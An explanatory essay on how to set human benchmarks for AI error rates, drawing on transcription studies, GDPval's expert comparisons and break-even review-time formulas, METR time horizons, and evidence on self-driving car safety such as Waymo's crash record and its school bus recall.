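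Radiologists can miss something large when they are looking for something else. In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for nodules and pasted a picture of a gorilla into the last scan. Twenty didn't see it. Radiologists also disagree about errors in written reports. In *Generative Large Language Models Trained for Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports* (2025), two radiologists reviewed 200 reports that a model had flagged as containing errors. Both confirmed the error in 99 reports, and only one did in another 64. The model was therefore right about half the time if both radiologists must confirm an error, or about four-fifths of the time if one is enough.

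Lawyers reviewing documents for a court case can disagree about which ones are relevant. In *Document Categorization in Legal Electronic Discovery* (Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot, 2010), two teams redid part of a completed review. Each team agreed with the original decision on roughly three-quarters of documents. Two computer systems agreed with the original decisions at least as often as the human teams did. Those systems predate today's language models, so the results are little evidence about current AI, but they show that matching lawyers' consistency can be a low standard.

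### Whose error rate sets the bar

The human benchmark could be the average worker, a careful one, the best one, or a worker plus the colleagues who check the work. The choice matters. For example, two companies measured how accurately people transcribed the same speech recordings and got different results.

Transcription accuracy is usually measured by the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. In 2016 Microsoft announced in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* that its software had matched people at transcribing phone calls. To measure how professionals normally perform, it had sent the recordings to its usual contractor, where one person transcribes and a second corrects. IBM doubted the result. For *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017), Saon, Kurata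 and colleagues hired three transcribers with good records, who listened to each recording three or four times, and a senior fourth who checked their work. IBM's software had a word error rate of 5.5% on calls between strangers and 10.3% on calls between friends and family.

| Whose work sets the bar | Strangers (AI: 5.5%) | Friends and family (AI: 10.3%) |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's contractor, everyday work | 5.9%: AI passes | 11.3%: AI passes |
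| IBM's three transcribers, average, no check | 5.7%: AI passes | 7.9%: AI fails |
| The best of the three, no check | 5.3%: AI fails | 6.9%: AI fails |
| The three, average, after the check | 5.3%: AI fails | 7.4%: AI fails |
| The best of the three, after the check | 5.1%: AI fails | 6.8%: AI fails |

The same software is better than people or worse than people, depending on the row. The biggest jump on the family calls is between the first two rows, and it has nothing to do with checking, since Microsoft's figure already includes a second listener. Care seems to explain it. On another set of recordings, Microsoft's paper notes, earlier researchers had found differences of 4.1% to 4.5% between extremely careful transcripts and 9.6% between quick ones. (Even the left-hand column flatters the software a little, because 36 of the 40 speakers in that test also appeared in its training data.)

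Some of the remaining transcription "errors" are matters of judgment. *Disfluencies and Human Speech Transcription Errors* (2019) cites a finding that 95% of the differences between very careful transcribers are judgment calls about things like contractions and stumbles.

*A large-scale corpus of religious radio broadcast transcripts from webstream recordings* (2026) reports that software differed from a human transcript on 5.14% of words, while two human transcripts of the same audio differed on 2.57%. The 2.57% includes both people's errors, so if those errors rarely coincide, each person got about 1.3% of words wrong. The 5.14% also includes the human transcript's errors, and subtracting them leaves about 3.9% for the software. By this estimate, the software's error rate is lower than 5.14%, but it makes around three times as many errors as a person, rather than the twice as many that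 the reported figures suggest.

A company should use the row for the process the AI would replace. If a rushed temp now types the invoices and nobody checks them, the benchmark is the temp's error rate, but if a colleague checks them, it is the rate that remains after the check. Suppose the temp gets 1% of invoices wrong and the colleague catches half of those errors, leaving 0.5%. An AI with an error rate of 0.8% is more accurate than the temp alone but less accurate than the temp and colleague together. If the colleague stays on to check the AI and catches half of its errors, the rate falls to 0.4%, below the pair's 0.5%. Comparing an unchecked AI with checked people, or the reverse, confuses the quality of the worker with the value of the check.

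The kind of check can matter more than the skill of the worker. *Teaching spreadsheet development using peer audit and self-audit methods for reducing error* (2008) cites an experiment in which business students with at least 250 hours of spreadsheet experience made errors at about the same rate as novices. In *Preventing human error*, Barchard and Pace (2011) randomly assigned 195 students to type 30 data sheets once, type them and check by eye, or type them twice. Checking by eye left about 30 times as many errors as typing twice, and was not significantly better than typing once. A benchmark based on human work checked by eye could therefore be hardly any stricter than one based on unchecked work.

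When an AI would replace a whole department, the department's actual results, hard cases included, are a fairer benchmark than its best member's score on everything. One argument for using the best member as the benchmark, even when an average worker does the job now, is that replacing the department removes the option of sending hard cases to its best member. But the department's results already reflect that option.

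### Why people forgive machines less

McNeilly's double standard has some experimental support. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey had people watch a statistical model make forecasts, a person make them, both, or neither. The participants then chose whose later forecasts would determine their bonus. Those who had seen the model make forecasts were less likely to pick it, even when they had also seen it outperform the person. Both made mistakes, but participants lost confidence in the model faster.

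This isn't a general dislike of machines. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, found that people gave more weight to advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person, though experts in forecasting did not. The two findings are consistent if people expect machines to be right and then overreact when they see one go wrong. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey also found, in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

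Anyone who abandoned the better forecaster in these experiments gave up money, so doing so was a mistake. It is less clear that people outside the laboratory are wrong to lose confidence in an AI after seeing it make an error. The participants in the 2015 experiments who saw both forecasters could compare their track records, but most offices have never measured the accuracy of either their staff or their software. Copies of an AI also tend to share their flaws, so an office can infer more from an AI's visible error than from a clerk's. Losing confidence quickly is reasonable when one error predicts many others, but not after somebody has counted the errors on both sides and found that the machine makes fewer.

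### Equal error rates, unequal harm

The more serious objection is that a machine can make fewer mistakes than a person and still do as much harm or more. A word error rate gives every mistake the same weight. Harrington, Wormald and Buckley (2026), in *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors*, give the example of "I was at home". A transcript that drops "at" and one that reads "I was not at home" both have an error rate of 25%, but only the second reverses the meaning and could ruin somebody's alibi.

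Harrington and colleagues ran clear recordings of 13 young men from Bradford and Leicester through an open-source transcription system, which got about 10% of the content wrong. Most errors were substitutions, and 88.5% of those changed the meaning. About a quarter of the substitutions changed the meaning but still sounded plausible and read naturally, as when "I did look at that" became "I didn't look at that". The human errors in Saon and colleagues' test were sometimes milder. Their best transcriber most often confused a hesitation with "oh", while the software most often confused "and" with "in" on calls between strangers and "was" with "is" on family calls. But the transcriber confused "was" and "is" at least as often as the software did, so the difference is one of degree.

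A company can allow for this by comparing expected harm instead of errors:

expected harm per output = sum of (rate of each kind of error × cost of that kind)

Suppose a clerk gets 1% of invoices wrong and each mistake costs €20 to fix, so the expected harm is €0.20 per invoice. An AI gets only 0.8% wrong, but one in ten of its mistakes sends a large payment to the wrong supplier and costs €500, while the rest cost €20 each. Although the AI makes fewer mistakes, its expected harm is about €0.54 per invoice (0.72% × €20 + 0.08% × €500), more than twice the clerk's.

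Replacing human work with AI can also shift harm onto different people. Suppose a human transcriber gets 5% of words wrong for everybody, and an AI gets 4% wrong for nine speakers in ten and 10% wrong for the tenth. The AI's average is 4.6%, so it beats the human but doubles the errors for one speaker in ten. Harrington and colleagues can't show that this happens with their speakers, because they tested no standard accents for comparison and the leading systems also get 5% to 12% of words wrong on spontaneous speech. They also didn't measure how an ordinary typist would have done, though the three of them, who have extensive phonetic training, missed several of the software's errors on the first pass. But earlier work by Harrington did find that software performed worse for West Yorkshire speakers than for speakers of standard southern English.

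These concerns are a reason to set several human benchmarks, one for each serious kind of error and each group of people affected, and to require the AI to meet all of them. They don't justify demanding near-perfection. The errors of clerks and transcribers are also uneven, and an AI that works less well for one group than for others may still serve that group better than what it has now. Refusing the AI also means waiting, which does the most harm to people who have no human available to do the work.

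## The case for a first attempt that a person checks

An AI system that errs more often than the people who do the job can still save them time if they read its first attempt, use it when it is good enough, and otherwise do the work themselves. They lose only the time spent reading a bad draft, while a good one can save them most of a day. Whether the AI saves time overall therefore depends on how often it succeeds and how long judging a draft takes compared with doing the work. If judging takes a tenth as long, an AI that fails four times out of five is still worth trying.

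Offices already check first attempts by junior staff. A senior lawyer who asks a trainee for a memo expects to correct it, and sometimes to discard it, but doesn't conclude that trainees should stop writing memos. The lawyer also learns which subjects not to give the trainee. People who would use AI this way don't need it to beat the human benchmark, but they do need someone who can tell a good draft from a bad one.

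### GDPval's blind comparison

OpenAI's GDPval test put numbers on this argument in 2025. Patwardhan and colleagues had professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turn their own work into 1,320 tasks across 44 occupations. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and asks for a finished product such as a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a design file. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared an AI's version with a professional's, without labels, and ranked them. (The disguise was imperfect, since Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok.)

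The resulting win rate measures how often graders prefer the AI's version, not how accurate it is. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting, and two experts judging the same pair agreed only 71% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues had additional experts rate GPT-5's losing drafts. In about 29% of the ratings, the experts called the draft "bad" or "catastrophic". In another 23%, they thought it was better than the professional's version, and in most of the rest they found it acceptable but weaker.

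### The break-even win rate

Patwardhan and colleagues then worked out what the win rate means for an expert who tries the AI once, reviews the draft and does the whole task alone if the draft isn't good enough:

expected time = model time + review time + (1 − win rate) × human time

The expert always pays the first two costs, and pays the third only when the draft fails. A task took a professional 404 minutes on average, and a grader needed 109 minutes to assess a draft. GPT-5 was 90 times as fast as the professionals, which works out at about 4.5 minutes a task, and it won 39% of the time. That gives

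4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

which is 1.12 times as fast as working without AI. In money, with wages at the US median for each occupation, the gain is 1.18 times.

A speedup of 12% is modest, but GPT-5 produced it while losing most of its comparisons. A good draft saves the expert about 290 minutes (404 − 113.5), and a bad one wastes 113.5, so the expert can afford to lose this bet fairly often. To find out how often, set the expected time equal to the human time and solve for the win rate:

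break-even win rate = (model time + review time) ÷ human time

For GPT-5 this is 113.5 ÷ 404, or about 28%. GPT-4o, an older model, won only 12.5% of the time, so an expert who tried it first would have needed about 464 minutes per task, an hour more than without it. The o4-mini model won 29.1% of the time and just about broke even.

An expert can also keep asking for new drafts until one succeeds, which makes the expected time (model time + review time) ÷ win rate. The break-even point stays the same, but the possible savings and losses both grow. GPT-5's speedup rises to 1.39 times, while GPT-4o more than doubles the time the work takes. This assumes that every new draft has the same chance of success as the last one. If GPT-5 always succeeded on 39% of tasks and never on the others, a second try would only waste another two hours. Patwardhan and colleagues expect later tries to go better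 than the first, because a user would improve the instructions after each failure and get quicker at reviewing, but they didn't measure either effect.

Using averages also overstates the time the AI saves. Its win rate was highest on tasks of under two hours and fell steadily as tasks got longer, so the tasks the expert has to redo are longer than average. Suppose the AI wins on a 100-minute task and loses on a 700-minute one. With a 50% win rate and an average of 400 minutes, the formula would allow 200 minutes per task for redoing work, but the expert would spend 350 minutes per task.

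On the other hand, under the formula the expert redoes every draft that is worse than a professional's work. An expert who just wanted something usable would redo only the bad and catastrophic drafts, which are at most 18% of all GPT-5's drafts (0.61 × 0.29). The expected time would be about 185 minutes, a speedup of 2.2 times, but some of the accepted work would be weaker than the expert's own.

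### Newer models

Those results are for models available in 2025, and later ones do much better. Aman Arora's December 2025 review of the test by Patwardhan and colleagues covers GPT-5.2 and discusses a win rate of 70.9%. That figure includes ties, which is reasonable here because an expert could use a draft that matches a professional's. The best model in the updated results reached about 74% on the same measure.

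| First attempt by | Win rate | Expected minutes per task | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 464 | 0.87× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 398 | 1.02× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 360 | 1.12× |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.9%, with ties | 231 | 1.75× |
| A perfect model | 100% | 113.5 | 3.6× |

The last two rows use GPT-5's model and review times, so they are estimates.

A comparable figure is hard to find for the models of 2026. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes a public leaderboard with separate columns for wins and for wins plus ties. But OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the launch announcement for that model, gives its result on an adapted version of the test only as an Elo rating, the kind used to rank chess players. Elo ratings compare models with one another, so GPT-5.6 Sol's lead of 254 points over GPT-5.5 implies that graders would prefer its work about 81% of the time, but doesn't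 show how either would do against a professional. The newest model doesn't always score highest. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent tester, found that GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points below GPT-5.6 Sol on the adapted test and took roughly half as many turns per task.

### The limit set by review time

If a model won every comparison, the expert would never have to redo its work but would still spend 109 minutes on each review. The work would therefore go at most about 3.6 times as fast (404 ÷ 113.5). Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, a paper on how to measure the time that AI saves, compares this to Amdahl's law in computing, under which the part of a job that a tool can't speed up limits the speedup of the whole. Lijo quotes OpenAI's announcement of GDPval, in which the company said that models could do the tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts. That figure fairly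 describes the model's own working time but excludes the time people spend reading the result.

Once a model is good, quicker review helps about as much as better drafts. At a 70.9% win rate, either halving the review time or raising the win rate to 85% would increase the speedup from 1.75 times to about 2.3 times. Halving the review time would also raise the maximum speedup to nearly 7 times, which better drafts cannot do.

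The 109 minutes is probably the least reliable number in the calculation. The graders were new to each task and had at least two versions to read, so a manager who had set the task might be faster. But the graders could also compare the AI's version with a professional's, which a manager could not do unless somebody wrote one, and that comparison must make it easier to see what the AI got wrong.

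Patwardhan and colleagues also leave out the time it takes to review a professional's work, although in many offices a supervisor would review it too. If this review also takes 109 minutes, the work takes 513 minutes without AI, GPT-5's speedup rises to 1.2 times, and the ceiling rises to 4.5. Time spent writing instructions for the AI reduces the speedup. The tasks in GDPval come with full instructions, and GPT-5 did worse when the researchers cut them down. If the expert needs 20 minutes to brief the AI, then without counting review of the professional's work, GPT-5's speedup falls to 1.06 times and the break-even win rate rises to 33%.

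The most important assumption may be that the expert throws away a failed draft. Repairing it would often be quicker. If repairs took half as long as doing the task, GPT-5's speedup would be about 1.7 times. Trying the AI first would save time even if every draft failed, as long as the expert could repair each one in under 290 minutes. How easily drafts can be repaired varies a lot, as it did with the AI-built spreadsheets in *FrontierFinance*.

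### How often first attempts succeed now

The break-even formula shows how long review can take at any given success rate. If an AI succeeds on 46% of tasks, letting it make a first attempt saves time on average when the AI's time and the review together take less than 46% of the time a person would need for the task.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimated that the company's agents completed 46% of its researchers' two-to-four-hour tasks without help, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded 79% of the time when they monitored training runs but failed 75% of the time on complex code for running models. At those rates, trying the AI first on a task that takes a person three hours saves time on average only if the attempt and the review together take less than 142 minutes for monitoring.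 For the code, the limit is 45 minutes, so a researcher who needs an hour to check it would do better to write it.

OpenAI's figures may overstate how much the agents can do alone. The newsletter The Rundown AI noted that in an earlier OpenAI report, from September, people had stepped in on more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours, and the success charts excluded uncertain outcomes. The formula should include the time people spend stepping in as well as review time.

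METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures the length of task that a model can handle. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) defines METR's 50% time horizon as the time people need for software tasks that a model solves in half of its attempts. In March 2025 the horizon was about an hour. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on tasks with checkable answers. For a task at the horizon, a first attempt by the AI saves time on average if the attempt and the review together take less than half the time a person would need to do the task, or under 13.5 hours for a 27-hour task.

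The 27-hour horizon is uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error in the human times as large as the differences between people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3, which would put this one anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The speed of improvement changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

In METR's measurement, models succeed half the time on 27-hour tasks, while in OpenAI's, agents succeed slightly less often on tasks of two to four hours. This is probably partly because METR's long tasks have answers that a computer can check, while OpenAI's researchers assign whatever they need. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes disagreement over how to interpret the gap.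 It also reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that its staff found none of the designs useful. This is a problem for the first-attempt argument, because drafts are good and review takes almost no effort when a computer can check the answer, but drafts fail more often on work that calls for judgment, and a person has to read them closely to find out.

Success rates on other professional work vary with how difficult the tasks are and how strictly they are marked. FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, grades AI-written changes to software on whether the project's maintainer would accept them. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports a score of 49.1% for Fable 5.2, the highest in the company's comparison. If half the changes are acceptable, a maintainer saves time when reviewing a change takes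 less than half as long as writing it, though reviewing thousands of them raises other problems.

Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6 Astra met every criterion on 31% of attempts in a test of reasoning over professional documents. OpenAI reports 43.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol on its internal set of management consulting tasks. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) built a deliberately hard benchmark from areas chosen for their commercial value, such as chip design, law and quantitative trading. The best model scored 12%, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary office work. An expert would need to recognise a failed draft almost at a glance for a first attempt by AI to be worthwhile on tasks like these.

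### When the reviewer misses something

All these calculations assume that the reviewer accepts every good draft and rejects every bad one. If the reviewer instead notices only 70% of GPT-5's failures, the expert redoes fewer tasks, so the expected time falls from 360 minutes to 286 and the speedup rises from 1.12 to 1.41 times. But 18% of the finished work would then be drafts that a grader would have marked below a professional's.

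Lijo describes two analysts who each get an AI draft of a brief that would take 90 minutes to write by hand. One checks the draft against company filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft, doesn't check it and finishes in six minutes. The second analyst appears to have saved 28 more minutes, but whoever finds the two wrong figures later will have to deal with the consequences.

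Lijo cites a similar result from an experiment with management consultants. On a task chosen to be just beyond the ability of the AI of the time, consultants with AI finished faster than those without it but were 19 percentage points less likely to be right. AI doesn't always make people faster, either. In another trial Lijo cites, experienced programmers took 19% longer with the AI tools of early 2025. Lijo reanalyzes that trial's 246 programming jobs and shows that the data aren't enough to tell how often the AI helped. It could have helped on 3% of the jobs or on 82%.

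A reviewer can check every sentence in a draft, find no mistake, and still miss an important omission. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a test of AI agents on tax work, describes a client deciding whether to sell a flat in October 2026 or January 2027. The agent correctly answered that either date would meet the residence requirement for a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains. It didn't mention that the client would stop meeting the requirement around the end of August 2027, which would matter if the sale fell through and took a year to arrange again.

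To decide whether a faster but leakier process is worth having, Lijo proposes a break-even defect cost:

break-even defect cost = time saved per task ÷ extra escaped errors per task

Lijo gives the example of a tool that saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks. The tool saves time overall only if each extra error takes less than 600 minutes to deal with (18 ÷ 0.03).

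The same calculation works for GPT-5's worst drafts. Graders rated about 3% of its losing drafts catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, and Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their formula doesn't account for the damage from such mistakes. At most 61% of drafts lost, so up to 18 in 1,000 would be catastrophic. If reviewers caught 70% of them (an illustrative rate, as before), they would miss five or six. Trying GPT-5 first saves 44 minutes a task, or about 735 hours over 1,000 tasks. Assuming that the professionals would have made no catastrophic mistakes themselves, which GDPval didn't measure, trying GPT-5 first is worthwhile only if each missed mistake does less damage than losing about 130 hours of expert time. The paper's examples of catastrophic mistakes include insulting a customer, which would usually do less damage than that, and giving a patient the wrong diagnosis,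 which might do more.

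## Self-driving cars: whether beating human drivers is enough

An office can hold an AI's invoice record until somebody has checked it, but a car can't wait for approval. At 30 miles an hour it covers about 13 metres a second, and a gap in traffic would close before a reviewer could approve a left turn. A person can watch and intervene, or the car can stop and ask for help, but most of its decisions take effect unchecked. Its error rate therefore matters more than in any of the office jobs, and people usually compare it with how often human drivers crash.

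### What waiting would cost in lives

Regulators could allow self-driving cars as soon as they are slightly safer than human drivers, or wait until they are nearly perfect. *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) presents a simple model of this choice, built for RAND, a US research institute. The user enters how safe the cars are at first and how safe they are later, how quickly people adopt them, how much extra travel they cause, how much safer ordinary cars become, and whether cars already sold can be upgraded. The model then estimates road deaths each year with and without self-driving cars. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the 500 scenarios that Kalra and Groves ran.

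| | Early start | Late start |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at launch | 10% safer than people | Nearly perfect |
| Cars are about 90% safer by | 2035 | 2040 |
| Cars drive 80% of US miles by | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

The first few years contribute very little to this difference. If extra travel is ignored,

lives saved in a year = road deaths × share of miles the cars drive × reduction in death rate

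About 37,000 people died on US roads in 2016. If self-driving cars had done 1% of the driving and been 10% safer than people, they would have saved 37 lives. If they had done 80% of the driving and been 90% safer, they would have saved about 26,600. Starting early mostly helps by giving the cars more time to improve and people more time to switch to them. Misjudging the first cars' safety would do limited harm while they did little of the driving. If they did 1% of it and were 10% more dangerous than people, they would cause 37 extra deaths a year.

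An early start saved more lives in the long run in all 500 scenarios, and in the short run in most of them. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* reports that RAND compared policies that allowed the cars once they were 10%, 75% or 90% better than people. The result is not very surprising, because even the most permissive policy starts with cars that already beat human drivers. It could save fewer lives than waiting only if something else went wrong, such as a large increase in travel. The model also doesn't predict how fast the cars will improve or spread. In reality, nobody could buy a driverless car in 2020, although Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, opened a driverless taxi service in Phoenix that year.

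Kalra worried about something the lives-saved totals don't capture, which is that one bad crash could turn the public against the whole industry. That would forfeit the large savings of later decades, and Kalra thought the right bar probably lay somewhere between slightly better than people and nearly perfect. (Kalra's spouse ran a self-driving company at the time. RAND states that this had no influence on the work.)

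A year earlier, Kalra had considered an even lower bar in RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016). Cars that drove slightly worse than people would cause more crashes at first, but passengers could do something useful with their travel time, and developers might learn enough to make the cars safer than human drivers sooner. Kalra also notes that if the cars only had to match people, manufacturers might have little reason to make them any safer.

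### How many miles it takes to prove safety

In 2013 US drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher (this is the rule of three again). A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour, would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

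Showing that the cars are better takes much longer. If people have a death rate of h per mile and the cars have a lower rate c, then

miles needed = c × ((1.645 + 0.842) ÷ (h − c))²

The 1.645 limits the chance of wrongly declaring the cars safer to 5%, and the 0.842 gives cars that are safer an 80% chance of passing. If the cars' death rate is 20% below that of human drivers, the test requires about 11 billion miles, which would take the test fleet 500 years. A 5% difference would require 215 billion miles. Injuries and crashes are more common than deaths, so a 20% improvement can be detected after 161 million miles for reported injuries and 65 million for reported crashes.

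This is a problem for the early start in RAND's other study, because confirming that cars are 10% safer than people takes about 51 billion miles by the same formula. Waymo's fleet was driving over four million miles a week in February 2026. At four million miles a week, it would need about 245 years. A regulator could require cars to be 10% safer but couldn't establish from test driving that any car was. The human death rate would also change in the meantime, as it has since 1994, when it was higher, at 1.73 per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers would need other evidence, such as simulation, and that some uncertainty would remain when the cars went on sale.

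### The crash record so far

Large improvements are easier to detect than small ones, and Waymo's improvement over human drivers seems to be large. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same areas between 2021 and 2024. All three researchers work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers. The Waymo cars drove about 50 million miles without a human driver, and people drove 222 billion.

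Most of the work was deciding which crashes to count. Until 2025, companies had to report even an automated car scraping its underside while turning into a car park, whereas people leave about half of all crashes unreported. The researchers therefore read the descriptions of 736 crashes of automated cars, from Waymo and other companies, and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. A deployed airbag was enough for a crash to count, but a complaint of pain from someone who then left the scene was not. About 22% of the crashes qualified, and 64 of those involved driverless Waymos.

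Waymo had roughly 1.3 crashes per million miles, against about 4 for human drivers, or 68% fewer. The researchers' judgments about which crashes to count would have to be badly wrong to change the conclusion. If they had missed 32 crashes, Waymo's rate would still have been about half the human rate. The comparison may also understate Waymo's advantage, because its count includes crashes that a person should have reported, while the human count includes only those that people did report.

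According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. It was 4% higher in Austin, but the sample there was small because Waymo had only begun limited service in 2024. Waymos rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often, so they could probably have done little about many of the remaining crashes.

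Waymo publishes its own comparison with human drivers, which covered 271.3 million driverless miles by June 2026. The figures are crashes per million miles, regardless of who was at fault.

| Crash | Waymo | People | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone injured | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Anyone seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

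Waymo reports 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in Austin, where it has now driven 21 million miles. The bad result in the IIHS study was therefore probably due to small numbers, although that study counted all police-reportable crashes, not only those with injuries.

### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

To estimate how often human drivers crash, Waymo starts with police records and mileage for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates. It leaves out motorways, where its cars have driven few miles, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where they drive most. It also counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes, which changes the result by a factor of nearly two. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash per 200 miles driven, but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. A driverless fleet's record is like a single driver's,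 so it should be compared with the second figure.

The injury benchmark includes an allowance for the 32% of human injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without it, the human rate would fall to about 2.6 per million miles (3.77 × 0.68), and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to about 74%. The other two rows, for serious injuries and airbags, include no such allowance. Waymo can't adjust for the time of day because the human mileage data give only annual averages.

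These results don't establish whether the cars kill fewer people. At the national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths on average in 271.3 million miles. They would have caused none about 5% of the time and no more than one about 20% of the time, so even a record with no deaths would barely be evidence of a lower death rate. The 95% figure for serious injury or death is based on about three Waymo crashes, against 58 expected from human drivers, and all three could have been fatal. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to judge deaths separately. It cites a simulation of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in which its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but they come from Waymo's test of its own software.

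The record also covers only one company. Other companies must report crashes but not mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. *Tesla Robotaxis vs Human Drivers (and Waymos and Zooxes)*, a blog post that attempts a comparison, relies on guesses about how far Tesla's cars have driven and how often someone was in the driver's seat.

### Better than which drivers

The average crash rate includes drivers who are drunk or looking at their phones. As Goodall (2021) observes, a car that crashes at that rate is safer than a drunk driver but more dangerous than a sober one. Kalra and Paddock cite figures showing that alcohol was involved in 41% of fatal crashes. If drunk drivers cover few of the miles and none of those crashes would have happened without them, sober drivers have about 59% of the average death rate. A car 10% safer than average would then be about 50% more dangerous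 than a sober driver (0.9 ÷ 0.59 ≈ 1.5). Both assumptions make sober drivers look safer than they are, since a drunk driver isn't to blame for every crash that involves alcohol, but the car would still be more dangerous than a sober driver.

The right benchmark depends on which driver the car replaces. Almost any functioning self-driving car is an improvement on a drunk driver, but one that replaces a professional taxi driver should have to beat more than the average human. Waymo says that no public data give crash rates and mileage for taxi or ride-hailing drivers across a wide range of crashes. A group called Impact NYC compared Waymo with New York's for-hire fleet and reported that Waymo had fewer injury crashes but a higher rate of serious or fatal ones. Miller (2026), in the newsletter Changing Lanes, rejects that finding as wrong. The dispute is hard to settle because Waymo has had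 only a handful of severe crashes.

Waymo also has an advantage in a stricter comparison, against people driving newer cars. A study with the insurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles, found that Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general and 90% fewer than those driving recent models. Newer cars therefore explain little of the difference. The study doesn't compare Waymo with only sober and attentive drivers.

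### Dangers that an average can hide

In *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, the engineer Philip Koopman agrees that self-driving cars needn't be perfect, but considers a lower crash rate only the minimum. He imagines that every car in the US becomes autonomous overnight and that road deaths fall from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but that all 10,000 victims are children on school crossings, hit by speeding cars that have just run a red light. Koopman expects the public would not regard this as 30,000 lives saved.

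He is surely right about the public. It is less clear that a regulator should side with them if the only alternative is 30,000 more deaths. Regulators seldom face that choice, because a pattern as specific as the one Koopman describes has a cause, and engineers can often remove a software fault without giving up the technology's other benefits. The thought experiment is a good argument for making a company fix such a pattern quickly, but a weaker one for keeping people driving until it does.

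Koopman also worries that risk could move from one group to another. If self-driving cars protected everyone inside them perfectly but tripled pedestrian deaths, total deaths would still fall by nearly half, but the people put at greater risk may not be able to afford the ride. Waymo's record so far has not shown this pattern, with 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 86% fewer that injured cyclists. Those figures are not given separately for children. In January 2026 a Waymo struck a child near a primary school in Santa Monica, which led the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, to open an investigation.

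The clearest real example involves school buses. US drivers must generally stop for one that is loading or unloading children with its red lights flashing. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a Waymo software release of August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. Some cars that had stopped for a bus, or were about to, then drove on because the software treated them as being in the bus's way. The problem affected all 3,067 cars running the release. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions, and had installed a fix in every car by 17 November.

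The violations continued. Education Week (2026) reported in January that the Austin school district had documented 23 violations, some after the recall, and that districts in Austin and Atlanta had asked Waymo not to offer rides at the start and end of the school day. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents came after Waymo said the fix was complete. In one incident, a car stopped briefly and then set off while a student was crossing. Waymo replies that it has received no school bus citation since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026).

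Human drivers pass stopped school buses too, and the counts don't show whether Waymos do it more often, because they leave out how many stopped buses the cars met. Still, the case shows two weaknesses in relying on an average crash rate. Passing a bus rarely causes a crash, so the behaviour could continue for a long time without affecting the rate. A good record also comes largely from older software, and one release put the same fault into thousands of cars within weeks, faster than a bad habit could spread among human drivers.

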